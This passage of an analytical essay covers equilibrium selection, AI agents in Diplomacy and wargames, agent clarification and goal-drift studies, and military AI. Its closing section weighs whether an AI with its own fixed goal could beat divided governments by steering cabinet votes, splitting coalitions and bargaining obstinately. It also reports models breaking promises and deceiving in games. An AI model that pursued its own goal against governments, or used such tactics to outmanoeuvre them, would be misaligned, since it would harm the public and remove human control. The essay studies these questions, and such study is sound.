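Self-play has been very successful in such games. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program that learned from 163 million games against itself, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with four draws. Players can't see which enemy piece is which, so the program had to cope with a lot of hidden information, but it did not have to cooperate with anyone.

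### Two good plans that don't fit together

Now suppose two allies, A and B, have to attack through the same mountain pass. The northern pass leads to land that A wants more, and the southern pass to land that B wants more. If they choose different passes, both attacks fail. The table gives A's gain, then B's:

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| A goes north | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes south | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

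Both allies going north and both going south are equilibria, since neither ally gains by switching alone. Suppose each ally trains an agent by self-play, with copies of the agent commanding both armies. A's copies settle on the north and B's on the south. Both agents have excellent training records, but when they meet, both allies get nothing. Training them for longer in the same way would not help, because each has already learned its equilibrium perfectly.

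A can still guarantee itself an average of 2/3, whatever B does, by going north at random one time in three. But that is less than the 1 it would get from joining B in the south. It is also unstable for both allies to play safe in this way, because B's safe strategy is to go north two times in three, and if A knew this, it could average 4/3 by always going north.

### Why repetition makes it worse

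Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. Suppose two countries share a fishing ground and each year decide whether to limit their catch. If both do, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a single year, each country does better by overfishing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to overfish.

If the countries expect to go on fishing indefinitely, each can limit its catch until one of them violates the limit, and then overfish forever. A country that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. It does better by keeping to the limit if it values next year's catch at least a third as much as this year's.

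The same threat can support much less fair arrangements. If A limits its catch every year and B does so only every other year, A averages 1.5 and B averages 3.5. A could reasonably resent this, but refusing would leave it with 1. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any possible set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. The theorem got its name because many game theorists knew the result before anyone published it.

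Much of politics is repeated in this way. Governments trade with the same neighbours every year, and parties that share power may need each other again after the next election. They rarely know which round will be the last. So an enormous number of arrangements may be stable, just as the bargaining range can contain many settlements.

### Ways of choosing an equilibrium

Schelling thought people often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, now called a focal point. He asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would meet someone in New York if they could not arrange a place or time beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The game itself gives no reason to prefer noon to 11.40, so the answer depends on what people know about each other. Two visitors from different countries might choose different landmarks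 and fail to meet.

In a theory published in 1988, the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to choose among equilibria from the payoffs alone. Suppose each of two allies can attack or stay in camp. Staying is worth 3 whatever the other does. Attacking is worth 5 if the other attacks too and 0 if it doesn't. Both attacking is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it is better for both. Both staying is the risk-dominant one, because an ally that thinks the other equally likely to attack or stay would average 2.5 by attacking and 3 by staying. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later proposed a theory that did not.

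In the game of the two passes, neither criterion selects an equilibrium, because one is better for A, the other is better for B, and the risks are equal. Harsanyi and Selten's theory treats the two allies alike, so it selects the equilibrium in which each chooses at random, going to its own favourite pass with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

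A designer can also train an agent on records of how people play, so that it learns their conventions. This works only if the agent's future partners behave like the people in the records.

All these methods add an assumption that the game does not contain. Focal points require a shared culture, risk dominance requires a belief about what the other player might do, and human data require the future to resemble the past. The players' aims alone therefore don't determine the best choice, but in practice an agent can still choose sensibly. An ally choosing a pass, for example, usually knows something about its partner and can reasonably use that knowledge.

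### Diplomacy, 2021–22

Researchers have studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers of 1901 and compete for 34 supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of them. All players reveal their orders at the same time. Attacks often need support from another player's unit, and the support fails unless it matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages.

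Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria on the same map, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. Its play was superhuman but not perfect. Another program, trained specifically to exploit DORA, won 86% of its games even when DORA used extra search. The minimax guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium strategy, which DORA only approximated.

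The results with seven players were very different. The scores in the table add up to 100% across the seven players in a game, so an even share is 14.3%.

| Lone player | Its six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, a program based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
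| Program that started from human games, then trained by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that started from human games, then trained by self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

The two versions of DORA learned the same game by the same method from different random starts, yet each did badly among copies of the other. They had probably settled on different equilibria, like the agents at the two passes, though the researchers did not show that either was playing an exact equilibrium. Adding players does not always cause this problem, since self-play had already produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. In Diplomacy, the scores also add up to a fixed total, but France and Germany can both gain at Austria's expense by coordinating.

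Much the same team then anchored self-play to human behaviour. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players, which gave a set of move probabilities τ. During self-play, each player *i* then maximised

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

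where *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the expected score, π<sub>*i*</sub> is the player's own move probabilities, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far those probabilities are from the human ones. A large λ produces close imitation, and a small λ mostly maximises the score. The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumed that the other players had a range of values of λ but used a small one itself. In effect, it looked for strong moves that would still work among people.

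DORA and two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games against people, with one program and six people in every game. The Diplodocus versions averaged 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA was large. Human data seem to have given Diplodocus conventions that DORA could not have found in the rules. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to language, since an agent trained only with copies of itself would almost certainly not learn to speak English.

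Cicero, a program from Meta, played the full game of Diplomacy, including exchanging messages with other players. It predicted what they would do from the board and its conversations, made a plan, and wrote messages to fit that plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that across 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Gizmodo reports that it also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

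Cicero's messages probably contributed little to these results. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), researchers later restricted or blocked its messages, and its scores did not change significantly. They also found it less persuasive than human players. Cicero is therefore better evidence that a program can learn to choose good moves when playing with people than that it can persuade them to move to a better equilibrium.

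### Language models since 2025

General-purpose language models can use English and have a great deal of information about human conventions before they play their first game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), such models played full Diplomacy without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, but the game engine rejected 6–14% of the models' orders as invalid.

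The top two models, OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2, scored about the same when they could negotiate. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, roughly the value of three supply centres. Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take its allies' territory. That is possible, but with 20 games per model, the results with messages are consistent with o3 being anywhere from clearly behind to clearly ahead, so it is hard to say how much negotiation changed the gap.

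Talking should help in the game of the two passes. If A promises to go north and B believes it, neither has any reason to go anywhere else. Many promises in Diplomacy are different, because a player can gain by breaking them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models easily break public promises out of self-interest. A partner who knows this has little reason to rely on a model's promise when the model could gain by breaking it.

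Newer models are much better at strategy that involves talking. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they find and execute its leader. The resulting ratings imply that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, would win about 92% of games against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In one game, an evil player persuaded its leader to accuse it, so that the leader would look honest when the player was executed.

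However, copies of one model always made up the whole evil team, and copies of another made up the whole good team. The game was therefore a contest between two sides, and each model's teammates were likely to share its habits. DORA also did very well among its own copies. Neither Patel nor Duffy and colleagues tested models with human partners, so their results don't show how well current models fit in with people's conventions.

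In December 2025, Good Start Labs' *diplomacy-235b-lora* came out of 3,184 training runs in which an open Chinese model played France in Diplomacy against six copies of Grok-4-fast. An agent trained this way may learn to deal only with Grok-4-fast. Varying the opponents would reduce that risk.

### When one rating misleads

If the best strategy depends on the other players, so does the answer to which agent is best. Most rankings hide this by giving each agent one number. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use, the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other:

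$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. If they all play equally often, they get equal ratings, which wrongly predict a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match. If the organisers then add two more copies of B, A's average rises from 50% to 62.5%, though A plays as before. Such cycles can also occur in zero-sum games, as with spending plans in Colonel Blotto. But in a two-player zero-sum game, researchers can at least test an agent against the opponent that is hardest for it to beat. That test is less useful where success depends on cooperation, because almost any agent does badly if everyone else tries to make it fail.

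In a general-sum game, a rating can also reward behaviour that is harmful when it spreads. Return to the two passes, and suppose some agents insist on their own favourite while others are flexible and go wherever an insistent partner goes. Two flexible agents always meet, half the time at each pass, and average 1.5. An insistent agent gets 2 from a flexible partner and 0 from another insistent one. The table shows each kind's average score:

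| Share of flexible partners | Insistent agent | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |

A developer who tested agents mostly with flexible partners would rank the insistent one first. If everyone then adopted it, everyone would get nothing.

Published rankings often don't give enough information to rule out such problems. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* lists 15 older models by a single score, with Gemini 3 Pro at 60% and o3 at 58%. A gap that small could easily reverse with different opponents. Instructions also affect results. Duffy and colleagues raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three games in ten to nine in ten with prompts that urged it to attack. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results in negotiation tests can depend on the model and the set-up, which makes studies difficult to compare.

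Testing every agent with every other is more informative than testing each with a single opponent. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this for buyers and sellers, with each model in both roles. This can reveal, for example, which models get their opponents to accept deals that leave those opponents worse off than they would be with no deal. A test against a single opponent could miss this. Publishing the full table of results would also let readers look up how a model did with partners like those they expect to face.

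### What the objective leaves undecided

The third premise holds for two-player zero-sum games, at least in the sense that some strategy guarantees a player at least the game's value against any opponent. It is false of many other games, including alliances, trade and most wars. It can be false even when every player's objective is clear, constant and known to all.

But an agent can learn strategy even when a game has no single best strategy. Diplodocus did well because it combined an objective with information about how people play and looked for a good response to them. So the premise describes a limit on what an agent can learn from its objective alone.

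The additional information may be hard to get. Diplomacy players have left records of many games under the same rules, but a government may have only a few past crises from which to learn about a new ally, whose habits may have changed since. An agent that misjudges its partner's habits could do as badly as the one that waits at the northern pass while its partner goes south.

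## How general-purpose AI systems handle open-ended strategic tasks

Diplodocus had to train on Diplomacy before it could play, and its designers built the goal into that training. A general-purpose AI system takes its goal from instructions in ordinary language, after most of its training is over. For example, a minister can write "keep the strait open, lose as few sailors as possible and don't start a wider war". The system can work out what "open" might mean, ask whether the order of the list matters, and change its plan when the minister drops one of the aims the next day, without anyone having to write a new reward function.

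Written instructions can give a general-purpose system an aim that nobody thought of during training, such as letting prisoners refuse to go home, which answers part of the objection to machine strategists. But developers still train these systems with rewards, which affect how a system reads its instructions. A system that can interpret instructions, ask questions and revise its approach may also do these things badly.

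### Asking about an unclear goal

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, tested five language models on 48 computer tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for a total of 20,160 runs. Each task had one full set of instructions and six versions in which the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. In one task, for example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. The researchers judged every run by the original instructions:

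| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the limits | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered its questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The fall in success exaggerates how poorly the agents performed. Runs that sensibly stopped to ask a question counted as failures because nobody answered. An agent can also hardly obey a limit it has not been told about. For the last column, the researchers assumed that an agent that asked a question would then have done as well as it did with complete instructions.

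Answers to clarifying questions would have helped much more when a goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, probably because agents notice a missing goal more easily than a vague one. A war aim such as "restore stability" looks complete, so an agent might never ask about it. Agents also rarely asked about unclear limits, and usually finished the task anyway. In a limited war, such an agent might capture the right town by bombing targets across a river, even though its government wanted no attacks on the far side.

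The timing of an answer matters too. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at set points during the work. In one group of tasks with an unclear goal, agents that were never told the goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. This rose to 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% at three tenths, and by seven tenths the answer no longer helped. When agents could ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through, too late for an answer about the goal to help much. A government at war may be unable to answer early because it hasn't yet decided what it wants.

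Developers can train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with only written advice either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method instead rewards a question by how much the reply helps. If *q* is the request, *r* the user's reply and *a* the correct answer, this part of the reward is based on

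$$\log P(a \mid q, r) - \log P(a \mid q)$$

where a separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8 is worth about 1.4. The method requires a correct answer that the trainers know in advance. It can therefore teach an agent to find out what one person meant, but not which of two ministers to obey.

### Keeping a goal and changing it

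An agent should keep its goal when others merely press it to change, and drop the goal when someone with authority replaces it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested both behaviours with a simulated investment fund. The agent was told to maximise profit, but received news and messages from stakeholders urging it to cut emissions instead. They measured drift, roughly the share of the fund invested against the assigned goal. When *Technical Report* (2025) introduced this test, all the agents drifted to some extent. In the 2026 version, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

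The newer models did worse when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued away from that goal, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to it. An agent that joined a war in its third year would also inherit a long record of other people's decisions, and might treat their past actions as its assigned goal.

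In another test, the researchers changed the goal from making a profit to lowering emissions after 15 steps by editing the original instructions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, perhaps because they did not detect the edit. The version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before answering usually switched.

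The researchers also gave models two contradictory orders, one in the developer's instructions and one in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user. If a government gave such a system conflicting orders, its choice of model would therefore partly determine which order the system followed.

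### Six ways to win at Civilization

In the computer game Civilization VI, a player can win through science, culture, religion, diplomacy, conquest or the highest score. An agent has to choose a route while watching for rivals about to win by another. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.5 in 23 games against the game's built-in opponents in April 2026. The models won three games, all through science.

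A human player sees signs of rivals' progress on the screen, but these agents saw only the information they requested. Their written guidance recommended checking all six kinds of victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat. In eight of those defeats, the agent didn't check at all in the last 20 turns. An agent focused on its space programme could lose to a rival's cultural victory without having checked that rival's progress.

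The agents also often failed to carry out their own plans. Andrews and colleagues examined 142 specific commitments, such as founding a second city, and gave half credit for partial completion. The models scored between 48% and 66% within ten turns. Some missed commitments may have been sensible changes of plan, but the scoring counts these the same as forgotten ones.

Newer models would probably do better, as they have at Blood on the Clocktower. Nobody has tested a person or a simple program through the same text interface, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the interface. Civilization's victory conditions are fixed rules, so the game tests whether an agent can keep track of several of them but not whether it can cope without any.

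### Language models in wargames

Wargames for officials often have no win condition. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, an imaginary crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan that was designed to have no clearly best response. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9.

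The President gave the experts three priorities, in order of importance: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these priorities to the models' instructions made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often and the other two models hold fire less often. This may still be consistent with the priorities, since avoiding escalation came last. The models were much worse at representing individual players. Describing everyone on a team as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change what the team did. All three models are now long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

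In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models lead two nuclear-armed states through 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

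| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out three games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 was restrained when the crisis had no time limit and much more aggressive when it was about to lose at a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, however, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

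At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing, but the scoring gave models little reason to concede because one side's gain was always the other's loss. Real states in a nuclear crisis usually share a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. Payne also ran every simulation in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether the cultural associations of other languages can make models more restrained.

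Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, but did not state this in the code. The models pursued different objectives. GPT-5.2 described its objective in one game as regaining territory without using nuclear weapons, whereas Claude accepted a high risk of escalation in order to win. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side used a nuclear weapon in 40 turns, and one side slowly lost ground. Payne's rules count that side as the loser. A real government might have been satisfied with the result, so GPT-5.2's record of no wins in four games is partly due to the win condition.

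### Military use in 2026

Armed forces already use AI at several levels. *AGAMOTTO* mentions Thunderforge, an American project that uses language models to help senior commanders plan large campaigns. AGAMOTTO itself is a prototype for much smaller units and uses reinforcement learning. The program takes the mission, location and expected enemy from a squad leader's order, then searches for a good plan in a simulated battle. The researchers want it to produce a plan within six hours.

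The program's first mission is to attack and destroy an enemy squad of about ten soldiers with a squad of the same size. It gets 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad is destroyed. It also gets 0.45 for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. If these rewards add up, and ignoring some tiny rewards for movement, killing all ten enemies and losing nine of its own soldiers scores 5, while killing five enemies and losing nobody scores 2.25. Many squad leaders would prefer the second result. The leader chooses the mission, but the developers set the trade-off between completing it and losing soldiers when they chose the rewards.

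The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that the US military was using Maven, Palantir's targeting system, which included Anthropic's Claude, to suggest and rank targets in the war against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, said that AI tools helped his staff sift through data quickly and that people made the final decisions about what to strike. Targets are ranked by their importance to the military aim, so even a perfect ranking can't show whether destroying them will serve the political object.

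### Judgement and prediction

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines can predict what will happen but that people have to judge what the outcomes are worth. Suppose two advisers agree that an advance has a 60% chance of gaining a province, which both value at 20 units, and a 10% chance of starting a wider war. One adviser counts a wider war as a loss of 100 units, which makes the advance worth 2 on average, and recommends it. The other counts it as a loss of 300, which makes the advance worth −18, and would oppose it however accurate their shared forecast was.

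Current systems do more than predict, however. In Payne's simulation, the models weighed territory against the danger of nuclear war without anyone telling them how. These systems are good evidence against Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument if it means that machines can't produce judgements. The argument is stronger as a claim about who has the authority to make them. Claude and GPT-5.2 made different trade-offs in similar crises, and no government had chosen those trade-offs. A minister who asks such a system for the best plan may not realise that the plan depends on the system's choice of how much risk to accept.

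Hunter and Bowen object that command depends on finding a plausible explanation for incomplete signs, and that machine learning can only extend past patterns. Payne's models did produce explanations, including one that an opponent's misleading signals showed "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control". Hunter and Bowen could reply that the model was imitating explanations in its training text, but a commander would mainly want to know whether the explanations were right.

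The evidence is mixed on how well these systems predict an opponent's moves. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale where all-out nuclear war was 1,000. But when a deadline made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, its opponents kept predicting restraint because it had been restrained before. In one game, Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real attack, but still failed to predict the attack. Hunter and Bowen would expect this kind of error, though people make it too. In 1973, Israeli intelligence mistook Egypt's war preparations for another exercise.

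### How people learn from poor feedback

The case for human judgement depends on strategists having had a chance to acquire it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. One of his examples is a doctor famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill. The planners who bombed hamlets in Vietnam got similar feedback, because bombing a hamlet lowered its next security score and so made it look like the right target.

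Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people can trust it only when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had plenty of practice with good feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions. A general may command in one or two wars in a lifetime, against different enemies, and historians may never agree on whether the general's decisions were right.

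The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades. On average, the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Strategists rely on the same kind of forecasts, although Tetlock did not test command itself.

Sparse, late and disputed feedback limits both people and machines, so it is a poor reason to prefer people. People also learn strategy by reading history, taking part in exercises and arguing with colleagues. Language models have read much of the same history, including generals' self-serving memoirs. A model can also play thousands of simulated crises, more than any general has time for. But it will then learn whatever the simulation rewards, and in a game like Payne's it would learn to count giving up territory to avoid a nuclear war as a defeat.

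## Would an AI with one fixed goal have an advantage over divided opponents?

In all these wargames, people told the AI which side it was on. Some writers on AI risk worry instead about an AI that has its own goal and keeps it while the people opposing it argue about theirs.

An AI with one fixed goal would not need anyone to agree on what victory means. If its only goal were to keep its data centres running, it would succeed as long as they ran, even if the governments trying to stop it disputed for decades whether they had won. Conversely, everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, but AlphaZero's designers could have retrained it on different rules, and nothing suggests that it would have resisted. Whether people agree on a victory condition is therefore a separate question from whether an AI has a goal of its own.

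### The argument for an advantage

The argument that a fixed goal would help an AI against divided opponents needs five premises:

1. The AI's goal is stable.
2. Copies of the AI share that goal.
3. Its opponents' aims conflict and shift.
4. Stability and unity bring strategic gains.
5. The gains are large enough to matter.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI would usually protect its goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the present one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the coordination problems of human groups. He also saw exceptions, such as that an AI might change its goal to become a more trustworthy partner if others could see what the goal was.

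Korea and Iran are good evidence that governments' aims conflict and shift. The other four premises are more doubtful.

### A cabinet that can be led in a circle

A divided group may have no stable preference for an opponent to face. Suppose three equal factions in a cabinet rank three policies like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Escalate | Hold | Settle |
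| Faction 2 | Hold | Settle | Escalate |
| Faction 3 | Settle | Escalate | Hold |

The cabinet prefers escalating to holding, holding to settling, and settling to escalating, each by two to one. If it votes on two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes can choose the result.

The factions can make this harder by looking ahead. If the cabinet first chooses between escalating and holding, Faction 1 sees that escalating would then lose to settling, its last choice. It does better by voting for holding, which then beats settling. But even if every faction looks ahead, each order of votes still leads to a different policy, so the chair only needs to pick a different order.

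An enemy can influence which choices a cabinet faces, even though it doesn't chair the cabinet. Suppose the cabinet's current policy is to hold its position, and an AI wants it to settle. If the AI offered talks now, the cabinet would reject them by two votes to one. But if the AI first provokes the cabinet into considering escalation, a majority will choose escalation over holding, and a majority will then choose talks over escalation. After two majority votes, the cabinet has adopted a policy it would have rejected at the start.

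Such cycles require an unusual pattern of opinion. If each of three factions is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, a cycle occurs only one time in 18. It can't occur if every faction sees holding as a compromise between the other two policies and none ranks it last. Faction 3 ranks it last, like the Americans who said during the Vietnam War that their country should win or get out. Exploiting a cycle depends more on knowing the factions well than on keeping the same goal for years, so a human government could do it too.

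### Splitting a coalition

A wedge strategy is an attempt to break up an enemy alliance or stop one from forming. In a talk summarised by CNA (2022), the political scientist Timothy Crawford distinguishes wedges that reward one of the adversaries from wedges that put heavy pressure on them. In his article *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, he argues that the wedges likely to have significant effects are those that offer concessions or compensation to selected opponents. Coercion may push enemies closer together, but Izumikawa finds enough historical exceptions to doubt that rewards always work better. Izumikawa argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they face a grave threat.

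Crawford (2008), in *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41*, examines an important wedge between Germany and Spain. Spain had a chance to take Gibraltar and parts of Morocco with German help, but it stayed out of the war. Britain had let limited supplies of food and fuel through its blockade, and Spain would have lost those supplies by joining Germany. Hitler also could not promise Spain much of French Morocco without alienating the French government at Vichy.

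Whether an AI could divide its opponents depends on what its goal is as well as on whether the goal is stable. Suppose an AI controls resources worth 100, and two states attacking together have a 70% chance of taking them all. If one state drops out, the other has a 40% chance. An AI that wants to keep as much as possible would pay one state 15 to stay out, because that raises the amount it expects to keep from 30 to 51 (60% of 85). But an AI that wants to keep everything would refuse to pay, even if its goal is just as stable, because 85 is worth no more to it than 0.

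Paying a state to stay out can also create a commitment problem. If the state knows that the AI's goal is stable and requires ever more resources, it has good reason to expect the AI to come back for the 15. A stable and unlimited goal therefore gives every opponent the same reason to fight, although an AI that changed its mind more easily might not be more trustworthy.

Opponents with different goals can stay united long enough to win, as Napoleon's enemies did. In November 1813 they offered to leave France its "natural frontiers", including the Rhine, but he delayed and they withdrew the terms. In March 1814 Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. Their disagreement about Poland and Saxony brought them close to war among themselves the following winter, after they had defeated Napoleon.

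### When obstinacy pays

A side that never lowers its demands may get more from a deal, because the others know that waiting won't help. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two sides dividing a prize. Each is either flexible or obstinate. An obstinate side always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A flexible side can pretend to be obstinate, so both sides may hold out even though delay makes the prize worth less to them. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it seems that it really is obstinate.

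Let α<sub>*i*</sub> be the share that side *i* demands, *z*<sub>*i*</sub> the initial probability that it is obstinate, and *r*<sub>*j*</sub> the rate at which the other side discounts the future. In equilibrium, side *i* gives in at a rate λ<sub>*i*</sub> that makes the other side indifferent between waiting and conceding:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j(1-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j-1}, \qquad T_i = \frac{-\ln z_i}{\lambda_i}$$

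*T*<sub>*i*</sub> is how long side *i* would have to hold out before the other side became certain that it was obstinate. The side with the longer time is weaker and has to concede at the start with some probability.

Suppose an AI and a coalition each demand 60 out of 100, and the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. The averages in the table are for flexible sides that pretend to be obstinate:

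| Chance that AI is obstinate | Chance that coalition is obstinate | Coalition's discount rate | Chance that coalition concedes at once | AI's average | Coalition's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 75% | 55 | 40 |
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 78% | 56 | 40 |

In the first row, the two sides together lose 20 from delay. The AI gains if the coalition thinks the AI is more likely to be obstinate. It gains about as much if the coalition becomes twice as impatient, perhaps because of an election.

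However, the gain comes from the coalition's belief, not from the fixed demand. In the second row, an AI that really was obstinate would average about 54, slightly less than one that was pretending, because it would never give in, even to an obstinate coalition. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran the model as a laboratory experiment and found that human participants also imitated obstinate bargainers.

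Division can even make a side look more obstinate. Schelling pointed out that a negotiator whose legislature forbids a concession can refuse it more believably than one who is free to make it. An AI's fixed demand may also lie outside the bargaining range, in which case obstinacy leads to war instead of a better deal.

### What divided opponents do better

Division makes it harder to act but may make mistakes easier to catch. Suppose five advisers each have a 30% chance of misjudging an enemy. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong only 16% of the time. Five copies of one AI with the same 30% chance of error, all making the same mistakes, are wrong 30% of the time. Sharing a fixed goal doesn't prevent this, because the copies can still misjudge how to achieve it.

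Political scientists have debated whether democracies fight better for this kind of reason. Hungarian Conservative's *How Democracies and Autocracies Fight Wars* cites data in which democracies won 75% of their wars between 1816 and 1990. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam attribute much of this success to choosing wars carefully. Democratic leaders are more likely to lose office if they lose a war, and open debate can expose a bad plan before leaders act on it.

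Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, objects that earlier analysis left out draws, including Vietnam. President Johnson's top officials knew that escalation was likely to bring a long and costly stalemate. Johnson escalated anyway, partly because he feared that a backlash against withdrawal would destroy his domestic programme. Fear of the voters therefore contributed to a bad decision. Reiter and Stam dispute the criticism in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (2009).

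*Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) notes that democracies seem less likely to win as wars get longer. Impatience could explain this, and a patient AI could exploit that impatience by dragging out a conflict. But democracies may also choose wars they expect to win quickly, in which case their long wars are mostly ones that have already gone wrong. Autocracies are also a poor stand-in for a unified AI, because their leaders can be deeply divided, as Germany's were in 1917.

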